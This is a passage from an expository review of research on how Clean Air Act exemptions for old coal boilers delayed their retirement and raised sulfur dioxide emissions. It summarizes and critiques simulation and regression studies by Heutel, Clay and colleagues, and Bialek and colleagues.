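When demand is high, a utility needs both its scrubbed and its exempt plants. When demand is low, it can save money by turning down the scrubbed plants and keeping the exempt ones at full output. Stavins reports that a 1993 econometric study by Stanton found this pattern. Customers had paid for expensive control equipment that utilities then used less than they could have.

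Shifting one megawatt-hour of generation from a new plant to an exempt one can add about 44 lb of sulfur dioxide. Generating a megawatt-hour takes about 10 million BTU of coal. With the 3%-sulfur coal described earlier, an exempt plant without a scrubber releases about 50 lb, and a new plant that meets the 1979 standard releases about 6 lb.

If the same rule applied to both plants, both would have scrubbers and the utility would have no such reason to favor the old one. Compared with that rule, the exemption raises emissions by shifting output to the old plant as well as by delaying its replacement. With no rule, the new plant would probably have burned the same coal without a scrubber and released almost 50 lb anyway. In that case, the shift in output reduces the scrubber's benefit but does not raise emissions above the no-rule level.

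### Heutel's model of the owner's choices

In the earlier studies, researchers looked for statistical links between regulation, plant age and emissions. Heutel instead modeled the decisions of a boiler's owner, so that he could calculate how they would change under a different rule.

Each year, the owner can keep the boiler or replace it with a new one, which may burn either coal or a cleaner fuel (oil or natural gas). The owner of a coal boiler can also add a scrubber or pay extra for low-sulfur coal. Finally, the owner decides how much fuel to burn. The profit for one year is

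A·f(v, m, b) − F − xG − pcm − τu(e/m)

The first term is revenue, which depends on the boiler's age v, the fuel burned m, the type of boiler b and a random shock to productivity A. F is the price of a new boiler, which the owner pays only when replacing the old one. G is the price of a scrubber, and x is 1 in the year the owner adds one. Low-sulfur coal costs p more per unit than ordinary coal, and c is 1 if the owner burns low-sulfur coal.

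The last term is the cost of the federal standard, where e/m is emissions per unit of fuel and τ is an implicit tax on them. The actual standard is a limit, but Heutel treats it as a tax because both give owners a similar incentive to reduce pollution. He taxes emissions per unit of fuel because the federal limits are set that way, so an owner cannot meet a limit of 1.2 lb per million BTU by running the boiler less.

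The variable u represents the exemption and is 0 for an exempt boiler and 1 for any other. If the owner replaces an exempt boiler, u changes to 1 and the owner pays the tax on the new boiler from then on. Exempt status is therefore valuable, and a stricter standard makes it more valuable, which gives the owner another reason to delay replacement. In the general replacement model, a higher price for new machines causes a similar delay.

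In the model, the owner considers profit in all future years as well as the current one, because replacement has lasting consequences. A payment loses 5% of its value for each year it is delayed. Heutel calculated the owner's best choice for 72,000 combinations of age, equipment, exempt status, coal prices and productivity.

### The boilers and the estimates

Heutel used federal data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of them were exempt. Coal boilers made up 58% of the total but burned over 90% of the fuel. Only 14% of the coal boilers had scrubbers, and 34% used low-sulfur coal.

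Exempt boilers are nearly always older than regulated ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. Heutel relied on boilers between 16 and 25 years old because this group included both exempt and regulated boilers.

| Boilers aged 16 to 25 | Exempt | Regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapped each year | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Coal boilers with a scrubber | 11% | 56% |
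| Coal boilers using low-sulfur coal | 35% | 51% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the regulated boilers in this age group made up only 1.4% of the data. Their 2.3% scrapping rate is therefore based on a handful of closures. Boiler-level estimates that run to 2017 include many more.

Exempt status in this age group was also not random. Heutel could not determine why some of these boilers were exempt, but suggests that utilities may have bargained with regulators over the official dates. His estimate of the implicit tax is too high if the owners with the highest control costs were best at getting exemptions, and too low if owners with low costs were.

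The estimated costs have no units, but their relative sizes help explain the owners' decisions. The implicit tax on a 20-year-old coal boiler without a scrubber or low-sulfur coal would be 4.8 a year. A scrubber costs 61, a new oil or gas boiler 85, and a new coal boiler 1,803. New coal boilers cost so much more partly because they are much larger.

Adding a scrubber would reduce the tax on that boiler from 4.8 to 1.3 a year. At the model's discount rate, the savings would take about 40 years to cover the scrubber's cost. This helps explain why no owner adds a scrubber to an existing boiler in any of Heutel's main simulations. Real owners added scrubbers to only 36 existing boilers between 1985 and 1994.

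### Ending the exemption, or changing the standard

Heutel simulated three changes to the rule, starting in 1985, and compared each with a baseline of no change. He modeled a 10% stricter or looser standard by raising or lowering the implicit tax by 10%.

| Change in 1985 | Boilers scrapped in the first year, compared with baseline | Sulfur dioxide emissions in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption ended | About 350 more | Below 40% of baseline |
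| Standard 10% stricter, exemption kept | About 40 fewer | 90% of baseline |
| Standard 10% looser, exemption kept | About 50 more | 104% of baseline |

Ending the exemption puts old and new boilers under the same rule. Old boilers begin to pay the tax, and their owners no longer lose an exemption by replacing them, so nearly a fifth of the fleet closes in the first year. Owners replace almost all of the additional scrapped boilers with oil or gas boilers, which emit very little sulfur dioxide. Heutel notes that the emissions reduction of about 60% is slightly smaller than the 75% that Biewald and colleagues estimated for 1996. The two methods differ considerably, however, because Heutel let owners decide whether to replace their boilers and with what.

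Changing the standard by 10% while keeping the exemption shows the effect of stringency. A stricter standard makes exempt status more valuable, so owners scrap fewer exempt boilers. But owners of regulated boilers replace more of theirs, because a newer boiler lowers their tax. Exempt boilers are so numerous that total scrapping falls and the fleet gets older.

In Heutel's simulation, the stricter standard leaves an older fleet but cuts emissions by 10%, because owners decide not to build some replacement boilers. Almost all of these would have been coal boilers, and the number of new oil and gas boilers barely changes. Gruenspecht's argument about cars would suggest instead that an older fleet pollutes more, at least for a time.

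There are fewer coal boilers in total under the stricter standard than under the looser one, so some of the new coal boilers that go unbuilt would have replaced oil or gas boilers. Building fewer coal boilers would reduce emissions little if each one replaced an old coal boiler of the same size. The average coal boiler in 1985 also burned at least six times as much fuel as the average oil or gas boiler. When a looser standard encourages owners to replace oil or gas boilers with coal ones, the fleet becomes younger and emissions rise.

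Heutel suggests that fuel choice also explains why earlier studies found a delay but no increase in emissions. That seems less likely for the period Nelson and colleagues studied, because the federal government restricted fuel choice. In 1975, as part of the push to return to coal after the oil embargo, federal officials ordered 74 generating units at 32 utilities to stop using oil or gas as their main fuel, according to Clay and colleagues. The small difference between old and new boilers burning the same coal is a more plausible explanation for Nelson and colleagues' result.

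### How far to trust the simulations

Ending the exemption has a large effect even if owners cannot change fuels. Heutel repeated the exercise with a model in which owners could replace coal boilers only with other coal boilers. Emissions still fell by about 55%, but this time the reduction came from scrubbers. After ten years, there were four times as many scrubbers as in the baseline.

The result is much more sensitive to the form of the tax. When Heutel modeled a tax on total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, ending the exemption reduced emissions by only about 5%. Owners of old boilers could then lower their tax by burning less fuel, and most did that instead of replacing the boilers. He considers this version less realistic because the federal standards limit emissions per unit of fuel. That is a good reason to prefer his main estimate, but the reduction ranges from 5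 to 60% depending on how the model represents the rule.

A tax on emissions per unit of fuel does not exactly match the rule either. In the model, the owner of a new boiler pays much less tax if it burns low-sulfur coal, but under the 1979 rule the owner would still have needed a scrubber. The model also includes the price of a scrubber but not the cost of running it, so it cannot reproduce Stanton's finding that utilities ran plants with scrubbers less.

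The model matches the number of coal boilers and exempt boilers in each year fairly well, but it predicts that owners would scrap far too few old ones. Owners scrapped about 7% of boilers over 35 years old each year, while the model predicts 0.4%. Boilers of that age made up more than a third of the data. The baseline therefore includes many old boilers that would soon have closed anyway, so the model probably overstates the effect of ending the exemption.

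Another possible source of error is that each boiler in the model earns its own revenue, and the fleet does not have to meet a given demand for electricity. If owners replace large coal boilers with much smaller gas ones, part of the fall in emissions may come from generating less electricity. The version with fixed fuel types is less prone to this error, so its 55% reduction is the safer figure to cite.

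Heutel also warns that his model does not allow for new technology. If a stricter rule led engineers to develop cheaper controls, emissions would be lower than he predicts. He therefore reports only the first ten years after each change and advises more caution about longer periods. He also assumes that construction costs stay the same and that owners expect no further policy changes. A national market in sulfur permits began in 1995 and covered old plants too, so he did not use later data.

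Heutel's simulations support the claim that emissions were higher than they would have been under a rule that treated old and new plants equally. They count against the claim that a slightly stricter standard for new plants would have raised emissions. None of the simulations removes the standard altogether, so they do not estimate what emissions would have been without it.

### Preparing for regulation before 1970

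Utilities may have begun changing their plants in anticipation of the 1970 Act. If so, a study that starts in 1969 lacks a baseline from before the prospect of regulation affected them. Clay and colleagues (revised 2024) tried to avoid this problem by digitizing federal records going back to 1938, and assembled data on 784 fossil-fuel plants up to 1994. Their main results cover the 371 coal plants that opened before 1972, which were all exempt from the federal standards for new plants.

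The researchers start with a simple model of when it makes sense to prepare. A plant operates for two periods, and if a new rule arrives, its owner can pay a cost c for a retrofit that adds g to profit in each remaining period. If the rule arrives when the plant is young, the owner benefits in both periods and will retrofit if g(1 + β) ≥ c, where β discounts later profit. If the plant is old, the owner will retrofit only if g ≥ c.

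If a retrofit is cheap enough to be worthwhile at any age, the utility can build the cheapest plant now and wait to see what happens. Power plants are usually closer to the opposite case, in which a retrofit is too expensive at any age and the only good time to prepare is before construction.

Clay and colleagues suggest that the 1963 Clean Air Act suddenly changed utilities' expectations about regulation, causing a clear break between plants built before and after it. The act gave the federal government authority to control air pollution for the first time, although officials hardly used that authority in the next few years. If utilities had always expected regulation, each new generation of plants should have been slightly better prepared for it than the last, because it would spend more of its life under the rules.

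To test this, they compared coal plants in areas that failed to meet the national air quality standards (nonattainment areas) with those in areas that met them. State and local regulators still pressed exempt plants in nonattainment areas to cut pollution. The study therefore measures how air quality rules affected exempt plants and does not directly measure the effect of the exemption. The researchers defined productivity as the electricity a plant produced from its fuel, labor and equipment, without counting the harm from pollution.

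| Coal plants opened | Time in nonattainment | Productivity | Output | Fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1963 | Average | −18% | −24% | −21% |
| Before 1963 | More than 10 years | −32% | −44% | −40% |
| 1963–71 | Average | +6% | −1% | +2% |
| 1963–71 | More than 10 years | −5% | −11% | −4% |

These percentages are exact conversions of the study's logarithmic results, so the larger losses are smaller here than the figures Clay and colleagues quote, such as a 38% long-term fall in productivity at the older plants. None of the changes for the plants from 1963–71 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but there were only 65 such plants, and the average result does not rule out a productivity loss of about 6%.

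The timing fits a break in 1963. Plants that opened before 1955 and those that opened between 1955 and 1962 had similar losses, whereas a gradual change should have left the second group with smaller losses. When the researchers used only data from after 1963, the estimated effect on productivity shrank quickly toward zero. Nelson and colleagues' data begin in 1969, so they may also miss changes that utilities made earlier.

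### What utilities changed

Records from the time suggest that utilities prepared in several ways. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated the industry, reported in the late 1960s that new plants had taller smokestacks and better equipment for catching soot and ash. By 1970 it expected many new coal units to leave room for sulfur controls still under development. Clay and colleagues also found that plants built between 1963 and 1971 were about 15 percentage points less likely than those built before 1955 to be in a county with an air pollution monitor.

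Such preparation could protect a plant's productivity without reducing its sulfur dioxide emissions. Tall stacks only spread the pollution further, and a site without a monitor is less likely to attract attention. Plants from 1963–71 were no more likely than older ones to have scrubbers. The lack of a productivity loss at these plants is therefore not evidence that they were cleaner.

The older plants had fewer options, and their owners responded mostly by running them less. The owners also paid about 4% more for coal after an area first fell into nonattainment, and about 12% more after ten years of it, probably because they were buying lower-sulfur coal. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to install a scrubber. Clay and colleagues did not estimate emissions, but burning a fifth less fuel would cut sulfur dioxide by about a fifth even if the coal stayed the same.

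The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, owned ten coal plants built before 1972 and brought them into compliance only after a settlement with EPA in 1979–80. Eight of the ten switched to lower-sulfur coal, and only two installed scrubbers on any unit. Federal auditors put the total cost of compliance over the life of the projects at more than $14 billion in 2020 dollars, over half of it for more expensive fuel.

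Clay and colleagues also compared the cost of cleaner coal with the cost of the scrubbers required at new plants. When an area first fell into nonattainment, the average exempt plant's coal bill rose by about $1.3 million a year. Installing and running scrubbers cost the average plant built between 1978 and 1994 about $8 million a year. The comparison is rough, since plants differ in size and a scrubber removes far more sulfur than a modest switch to cleaner coal. Still, it suggests that an old plant could often satisfy local regulators for much less than a new plant had to spend.

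### Where the electricity came from instead

Older plants in nonattainment areas produced less electricity, so other plants had to produce more. Clay and colleagues found no sign that utilities shifted production to exempt plants in areas with cleaner air. Most of the production seems to have shifted to plants that opened after 1972, although the evidence is only descriptive. These newer plants were more productive, and the shift offset about half of the productivity lost at the older ones. The overall productivity loss was about 2%, or $2.3 billion a year in 2020 dollars.

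This is compatible with Stanton's finding that utilities favored exempt plants over new ones with scrubbers, because a utility could favor exempt plants in general while cutting output at those in areas with dirty air. Stanton looked at the order in which utilities ran their plants when demand was low, while Clay and colleagues looked at how nonattainment affected exempt plants.

Old plants also produced less electricity after 1972, though their generating capacity stayed fairly stable. Clay and colleagues report that plants opened before 1963 in areas that ever fell into nonattainment operated for longer than other exempt plants. They take this as a sign that utilities kept old plants to avoid building new ones under stricter rules. The evidence is weak because the comparison does not properly account for when each plant opened. By 1994, a plant opened in 1940 could have been running for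 more than 50 years and one opened in 1970 for only about 25, with or without an exemption.

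## Exempt coal boilers from the 1990s to 2017

Heutel's data included only a handful of closures among regulated boilers, too few to reliably separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. Bialek and colleagues had records up to 2017, when some of the regulated boilers were also decades old.

Exempt boilers were still a large source of pollution in the 1990s. In their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues count about 500 owned by private utilities or by commercial and industrial firms. These boilers emitted 5.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998.

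In the published version of the study, from 2025, Bialek and colleagues estimate that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. They estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

The researchers count a boiler as exempt if it escaped the scrubber requirement, even if it had to meet the 1971 emission limit.

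### What the published estimates imply

If a 2.4-point reduction in the annual retirement rate is a 60% reduction, the rate was 1.6% with the exemption and would have been 4% without it. The difference is small in any one year but adds up over a boiler's life.

| | Exempt (1.6% retire each year) | Regulated (4% retire each year) |
|---|---|---|
| Still open after 10 years | 85% | 66% |
| Still open after 20 years | 72% | 44% |
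| Time until half have closed | 43 years | 17 years |

The table assumes constant rates. In practice, boilers are more likely to close as they age, and closures cluster when fuel prices or rules change. The later rows are therefore better for showing the size of the effect than for predicting what happens to an actual fleet.

The exemption kept a typical boiler running for an extra 1,150 hours a year, which is about 48 days of continuous operation, or 13% of the year.

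A court case against Duke Energy shows how an owner can keep an old boiler running. According to documents that Bialek and colleagues cite in the working paper, a company representative admitted that by the late 1980s some of Duke's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. Inflation probably explains some of the difference, but spending this much on upkeep fits the general replacement model.

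### The boilers and the state rules

The working paper covers 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. Owners retired 542 of the boilers over the period, an average of about 1.5% of those in service each year. The data come mainly from annual federal surveys of power plants. Figures for operating hours and emissions come from EPA's hourly monitoring data, which begin in 1995.

No complete federal list shows which boilers are exempt, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2012. Bialek and colleagues therefore used dates to determine which boilers were exempt. Exempt status depends on when construction began, but the federal surveys record when a boiler started generating, which can be years later. For utility boilers that started between 1981 and 1988, they looked up construction dates one by one, in some cases by contacting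 the plant.

Boilers at factories and other businesses came under similar requirements later, from 1984 for those above 29 megawatts and from 1989 for those above 2.9 megawatts. These later dates help to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age, because a factory boiler could be exempt when a utility boiler built in the same year was not.

Some boilers lost their exemption when their owners modified them, but the researchers classified each boiler by its original status. Otherwise, the boilers that owners thought worth upgrading would have moved into the regulated group and made regulated boilers seem to last longer than they did. The estimates therefore measure the effect of starting out exempt, including for boilers that later had to install controls.

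State rules were the other large gap in the records. An old boiler in a state with a strict sulfur limit gains less from a federal exemption than one in a state with no limit. The researchers compared EPA summaries from 1976 and 1977 with state codes from the 2000s and current codes. They assumed that a rule had never changed if all three sources agreed, and otherwise traced when it changed. Some states limited emissions per unit of heat, others limited the sulfur in the coal, and a few set separate rules for individual counties or boilers.

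The study leaves out California and Ohio because their rules were so complicated, and Maine and Pennsylvania because their air quality regions did not follow county lines. Ohio and Pennsylvania had some of the country's largest coal fleets, so total extra pollution nationwide was probably higher than the study's estimate.

### The regression

Bialek and colleagues use nearly the same equation for three outcomes: how many hours a boiler runs in a year, whether it survives the year, and how much sulfur dioxide it emits per megawatt of capacity for each hour it runs. In simplified form,

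outcome = β₁·X + β₂·A + β₃·A·X + β₄·L + β₅·L·X + β₆·S + β₇·S·X + other controls + error

where X is 1 for an exempt boiler and 0 for a regulated one, A is 1 in a nonattainment area, and S is the boiler's size. L measures how strict the boiler's emission limit is. It equals 1 divided by the limit in pounds per million BTU, taking whichever of the state limit and the early federal limit is stricter. A limit of 1.2 lb gives 0.83. For a boiler with no limit, the researchers assume 10 lb, far above what boilers normally emit, which gives 0.1.

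The terms that multiply X by other variables let the exemption's effect vary by boiler. The total effect on a boiler is β₁ + β₃·A + β₅·L + β₇·S.

The other controls include the boiler's age, growth in electricity demand, the price of gas relative to coal, and the price of federal sulfur permits. The equation also accounts for lasting differences between states and between owner types, and for changes that affected every boiler in the same year.

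An owner who expects to close a boiler soon might buy low-sulfur coal instead of paying for a scrubber. Low-sulfur coal would then appear to cause closures. To avoid this, the researchers predict the sulfur content of each boiler's coal from that of coal mined nearby. Coal is expensive to transport, so nearby deposits strongly affect what a plant burns, and the owner's plans for the boiler don't affect the deposits.

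### Weaker effects under strict local regulation

The exemption made much less difference where old boilers faced other pressure to reduce pollution. The table applies the working paper's coefficients to the smallest boilers, for which the size terms are close to zero. Each figure is the difference between an exempt boiler and a regulated one in the same situation.

| Smallest boilers | Extra hours a year | Yearly chance of survival | Extra sulfur dioxide per megawatt per hour |
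|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-air area, no emission limit | 2,490 | +3.2 points | 3.8 lb |
| Clean-air area, limit of 1.2 lb | 2,210 | +2.7 points | 3.1 lb |
| Nonattainment area, no emission limit | 590 | −1.8 points | 1.0 lb |

These effects are much larger than the working paper's average, mainly because larger boilers benefit less from the exemption. Large boilers already run most of the time, so they have few hours to add. A scrubber also costs less per megawatt on a large boiler, so more owners of large exempt boilers may have found one worth installing.

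A limit of 1.2 lb reduces the effect of exemption on running hours by only about a tenth, while being in a nonattainment area reduces it by three-quarters. The effect on survival reverses in nonattainment areas, where exempt boilers are more likely to close than regulated ones. This negative estimate combines several uncertain ones and may not differ reliably from zero. Still, it contradicts Clay and colleagues' data, which suggest that old plants in such areas stayed open longer.

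This result is surprising because the exemption should be worth most in nonattainment areas, where new plants need offsets. In 2001, these offsets cost $6,000 to $7,667 for each ton of sulfur dioxide per year. Bialek and colleagues suggest that state officials, the press and the public put more pressure on old plants in these areas. They cite a 2020 study by Raff and Walter, which found that the owners of some exempt boilers there voluntarily reduced emissions.

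Judging by the coefficients, this is only part of the explanation. An exempt boiler in a nonattainment area ran about 820 fewer hours a year than a similar one in cleaner air, which fits Clay and colleagues' finding that old plants in such areas lost output. But regulated boilers ran about 1,080 more hours a year in nonattainment areas than in cleaner ones. The offset requirement may be responsible, since it discourages new plants and so protects boilers already in the area, including regulated ones.

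### Separating the exemption from age

In the working paper, exempt boilers on average ran fewer hours than regulated ones and were more likely to have retired, the opposite of the regression estimate. They were also older and smaller, which would produce the same pattern without any exemption. The estimated benefit of the exemption appears only after the regression adjusts for such differences, so it depends on the adjustment being right.

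As evidence separate from the regression, Bialek and colleagues grouped boilers by the decade they entered service and calculated the share of each group still open in 2014. As expected, the share was higher for newer boilers, up to those from 1973–82. It was slightly lower for boilers from 1983–92, most of which had to meet the new rules, even though they were ten years newer. Boilers from 1993–2002 were only slightly more likely to still be open than those from 1973–82.

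The exemption would produce a break at that point, but the break could have another cause, because the groups also differ in size, location and ownership. The comparison also leaves out boilers that closed before 1985, so it overstates how long boilers in the oldest groups lasted.

The researchers argue that any remaining error probably makes the exemption's effect look too small. If boiler technology improved over time, regulated boilers should have lasted longer and run more than exempt ones, which would hide some of the exemption's benefit. This argument is reasonable but weaker for coal boilers than for many other machines, because new coal plants had largely stopped becoming more efficient by the 1970s.

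The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. A boiler from 1950 appears in the 1990 retirement data only if it had already lasted 40 years. Its owner may have kept it because it was unusually reliable or well located, while worse boilers of the same age had closed. Regulated boilers had gone through much less of this selection. Controlling for age does not fully solve the problem, because no regulated boilers were that old.

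Comparing boilers built shortly before and after the rules changed is a more convincing test. The researchers repeated the analysis with 416 boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, 125 of them exempt, and found smaller effects in the same direction. The effects were also smaller when the researchers classified every boiler that started operating after the cutoff as regulated, even if construction had begun earlier.

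Bialek and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to errors in classifying boilers, which matter more in these tests. They may be right, but the effects would also shrink if the main estimates partly reflected the boilers' age. The evidence is weakest for retirement because so few boilers from 1975–88 had closed that the researchers could not estimate the effect on survival from that group alone. The estimates for running hours and emissions use much more information because both vary every year at every boiler.

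The results also depend on who owned the boilers. The main estimates cover boilers owned by private utilities and by commercial and industrial firms, since the exempt status of these boilers was easiest to establish. Including other owners, such as state and city utilities, reduced the estimated effect on the smallest boilers' running hours by almost half. Public utilities may have had aims other than reducing costs, or the researchers may have misclassified more of the publicly owned boilers.

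### How exempt boilers came to run more

Scrubbers use some of the electricity a plant generates, which gives exempt boilers an advantage. In the working paper, regulated plants delivered 92.1% of their electricity to the grid on average. For exempt boilers of the same age and size, the share was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher. That difference is far too small to explain hundreds of extra operating hours a year, so most of the advantage must come from other costs, such as the chemicals and maintenance that a scrubber needs.

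Bialek and colleagues estimated the effect of the exemption separately for each of the 24 hours of the day and found that exempt boilers ran about 16 extra minutes in every one, whereas Stanton's finding about periods of low demand would suggest a larger increase at night. Over a full year, this would come to nearly 2,400 hours, so the estimate appears to describe small boilers with few other limits rather than the average boiler. The even spread matters more than the size of the estimate, because it means that exempt boilers also replaced other plants when demand was highest.

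Until about 2010, exempt boilers ran roughly 1,000 hours a year more than they would have without the exemption. After that, the working paper finds no statistically significant effect on hours. The effect on survival continued but became much less stable. By then, new environmental rules and cheap natural gas were changing the market for all coal plants. The gap in emission rates had started narrowing earlier, as owners of exempt boilers added scrubbers or made modifications that ended the exemption.

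### Three ways the exemption adds pollution

The exemption can raise emissions by making old boilers run more, close later or run with weaker controls. The researchers combine the three effects in a formula, which Bialek and colleagues set out most clearly in slides from a 2023 talk. In slightly different notation,

extra emissions = (Δh·N + ΔN·h)·(I_old − I_new) + H·ΔI

Here N is the number of exempt boilers, h is the hours each one runs in a year, and H is their total hours, N × h. I_old and I_new are the emissions per hour at exempt and regulated boilers. Each Δ is the change caused by the exemption.

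The formula assumes that total electricity from coal stays the same, so an extra hour at an exempt boiler replaces an hour at a regulated one and adds only the difference between their emissions. The last term covers the hours that an exempt boiler would have run even if the rules had applied to it, but with lower emissions.

To compare the parts, suppose 500 exempt boilers each run 6,000 hours a year and emit 1.5 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour, while a newer, regulated boiler emits 0.5 tons. Regulation would have cut the exempt boilers' emissions only to 1.2 tons an hour, because some of the gap between old and new boilers comes from other differences, such as the coal available nearby. These figures are invented, but the effects on hours and retirement, 1,150 hours and 2.4 percentage points, are published estimates.

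In the first year, the extra running adds 1,150 × 500 × 1.0 = 575,000 tons. The exemption also keeps 12 boilers open that would otherwise have closed, which adds 12 × 6,000 × 1.0 = 72,000 tons. The weaker controls add 500 × 6,000 × 0.3 = 900,000 tons.

The effect of later closure is small at first but grows over time. After ten years, 426 of the exempt boilers would still be open, compared with 332 if they had been regulated. The other two effects shrink as exempt boilers gradually close.

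| Source of extra emissions (tons a year) | First year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| More running hours | 575,000 | 489,000 |
| Later closure | 72,000 | 559,000 |
| Weaker controls | 900,000 | 766,000 |
| Total | 1,547,000 | 1,814,000 |

At these rates, the number of boilers that the exemption keeps open would grow for almost 38 years. A study of only the first few years after a rule took effect would miss most of the pollution from delayed closures.

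Adding the three parts counts some pollution twice. The weaker-controls figure includes every hour the old boilers run, but without the exemption some of those hours would have moved to new boilers. Calculating the fleet's first-year emissions separately with and without the exemption gives a difference of about 1.34 million tons, not 1.55 million. The working paper adds its parts in the same way, which probably makes its total somewhat too high.

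The assumption about coal has the opposite effect. If old boilers had been more expensive to run, gas plants would probably have replaced some of them, and emissions would have fallen further than the formula accounts for. Bialek and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound. The double counting makes that less certain, because it is unclear which error is larger.

The working paper measures all of these effects against a scenario in which every coal boiler had been subject to the new-plant rules since 1977. It does not estimate emissions with no rules at all.

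### The working paper and the published article

The main results changed considerably between the two versions.

| | Working paper, 2022 | Published article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Extra running hours a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Yearly damage, at most | $65 billion | $2.5 billion |

The retirement percentages in the working paper and the published article are not directly comparable. In the working paper, Bialek and colleagues describe the 1.5-point reduction as 84%, compared with 60% in the published article, but they calculated the 84% relative to the average retirement rate in their sample, about 1.8%. If exempt boilers retired at about that rate, regulated ones would have retired at about 3.3%, and the reduction relative to them would be 45%. The published effect is therefore larger by either measure.

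The damage estimate fell by a factor of 26 even though the effects on retirement and running hours both grew. The published abstract does not explain why, but the change must come from the number of extra tons emitted, the harm assigned to each ton, or both.

Bialek and colleagues estimated in the working paper that the exempt boilers would have emitted about 1.6 million fewer tons in 1998 if the rules had applied to them. They multiplied the extra tons in each county by an estimate of the harm from one additional ton emitted there, using values for 2011. The total of $65 billion, in 2000 dollars, is about $40,000 a ton. Damage of $2.5 billion from the same number of tons would be only about $1,600 a ton.

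The researchers warned in a footnote that this method tends to overstate the total, because the harm from one additional ton differs from the average harm from more than a million. They also applied 2011 values to pollution from 1998. Either problem could justify a lower figure, though not obviously a reduction this large.

The published figure is better to cite because it is more recent and peer-reviewed. It is still only a rough guide, since Bialek and colleagues describe the calculation behind it as conservative and "back-of-the-envelope". The figure covers only sulfur dioxide. Old boilers also emit carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot, so the full damage would be higher.

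The working paper's estimate of extra tons is also well below earlier estimates. A reduction of 1.6 million tons is about 30% of what the exempt boilers emitted in 1998, although the paper estimates reductions of up to 70% in some years. Biewald and colleagues reached their 75% by assuming that every plant met the new-plant level. The working paper instead uses the average differences that remain between exempt and regulated boilers after adjusting for size, coal and state rules, so its lower figure reflects how these groups actually differed more than what the best controls could have achieved.

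### Built under the rules, or brought under them later

Most of the regulated boilers in the study had scrubbers from the start. The estimates therefore compare how long boilers last when built under the strict rules with how long they last when built before them. Applying the rules to a 30-year-old boiler is different, because its owner has to choose between an expensive retrofit and closing it.

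Predictions of how many boilers would close without the exemption vary widely. In Heutel's simulation, nearly a fifth of all boilers close in the first year after the exemption ends. The published estimates from Bialek and colleagues imply a difference of about the same size, but only after ten years. Biewald and colleagues expected few closures. They calculated that the exemption saved existing coal plants about $9 billion a year in pollution control costs, but thought most could pay those costs and stay open.

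These results conflict less than they seem to. Suddenly ending the exemption would probably close the weakest boilers at once, as in Heutel's simulation. Owners who had just paid for scrubbers would then have good reason to keep their boilers running long enough to recover the money. The retirement rate could jump in the first few years and later fall below the 4% implied for regulated boilers. The estimate of 2.4 points a year is therefore a poor prediction for any particular year after the exemption ended.

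### Other countries and industries

Evidence from other countries also links grandfathering to longer-lived power plants. Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues (2020) compared countries by how differently they regulated old and new plants. Plants retired at a significantly higher age where the difference was greater, according to Bialek and colleagues' account of the study. The comparison is less precise than one between boilers in the same state because countries also differ in their fuel supplies and electricity markets, but the finding makes it less likely that the American result comes only from some peculiarity of the 1977 rules.

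Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) studied whether companies investing abroad buy an existing plant or build a new one. If a country's strict environmental rules exempt existing plants, buying one becomes more attractive. The companies' choices were consistent with such exemptions being common, but Bialek and Weichenrieder did not measure the exemptions.

Levinson (1999) found that equipment in two American manufacturing industries, commercial printing and paint, was not significantly older in states that exempted existing plants than in states that did not. The exemptions may still have had some effect in these industries, but the finding suggests that it was much weaker than for coal boilers.

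The cost of the controls may explain the difference. EPA estimated in 2001 that pollution controls made up 20 to 27% of the capital cost of a coal unit with a scrubber and 23 to 31% of its yearly generating costs. Exemptions delay replacement longer when controls are expensive and equipment is long-lived. Both are true of coal boilers, so the effect measured for them is probably near the upper end of what exemptions cause elsewhere.

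## The modification rule and the lawsuits over plant upgrades

A coal boiler lasts for decades only if its owner keeps replacing the parts that wear out. Since 1977, some of those replacements have been enough to bring an old boiler under New Source Review and end its exemption. The rule was meant to stop owners from rebuilding an old plant piece by piece to avoid the standards for new ones. But it also gives them a reason to put off repairs and improvements that would otherwise pay for themselves.

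### When an upgrade ends the exemption

The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of" a source of pollution that increases its emissions. Under the EPA regulations that Hsu quotes, a change is a major modification only if the project itself causes a significant increase in emissions and the plant's total emissions also rise significantly once the owner counts other recent increases and reductions there. For sulfur dioxide, "significant" means 40 tons a year.

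The rule applies only to large sources of pollution, but the threshold is low. For certain listed industries, including coal power, it is 100 tons of a pollutant a year, according to EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). A 100-megawatt boiler without a scrubber can emit that much sulfur dioxide in less than two days.

Routine maintenance, repair and replacement do not count as a change, and neither does running an unmodified boiler for longer. But the regulations do not define "routine". In *New Source Review*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Van Doren and Taylor (2003) write that EPA preferred to settle such matters in informal negotiations with each owner.

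Judges generally considered a project's nature, extent, frequency and cost, but they disagreed about how to decide whether it was routine. Hsu reports that in a case against Ohio Edison, the court gave weight to the company's decision to record the work as a capital expense. In the case against Duke Energy, the trial court looked at what was normal across the industry. The choice of comparison can decide a case, because a boiler may need new steam tubes only once or twice in its life, while in a fleet of a thousand boilers some owner replaces a set every year.

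### Emissions per hour or per year

The outcome also depends on how EPA measures the increase in emissions. Suppose a 100-megawatt boiler without a scrubber burns the 3%-sulfur coal described earlier and emits 2.5 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour. Its worn tubes often leak, so it runs only 5,000 hours a year. The owner replaces the tubes, and the boiler then runs 7,000 hours a year at the same hourly emission rate.

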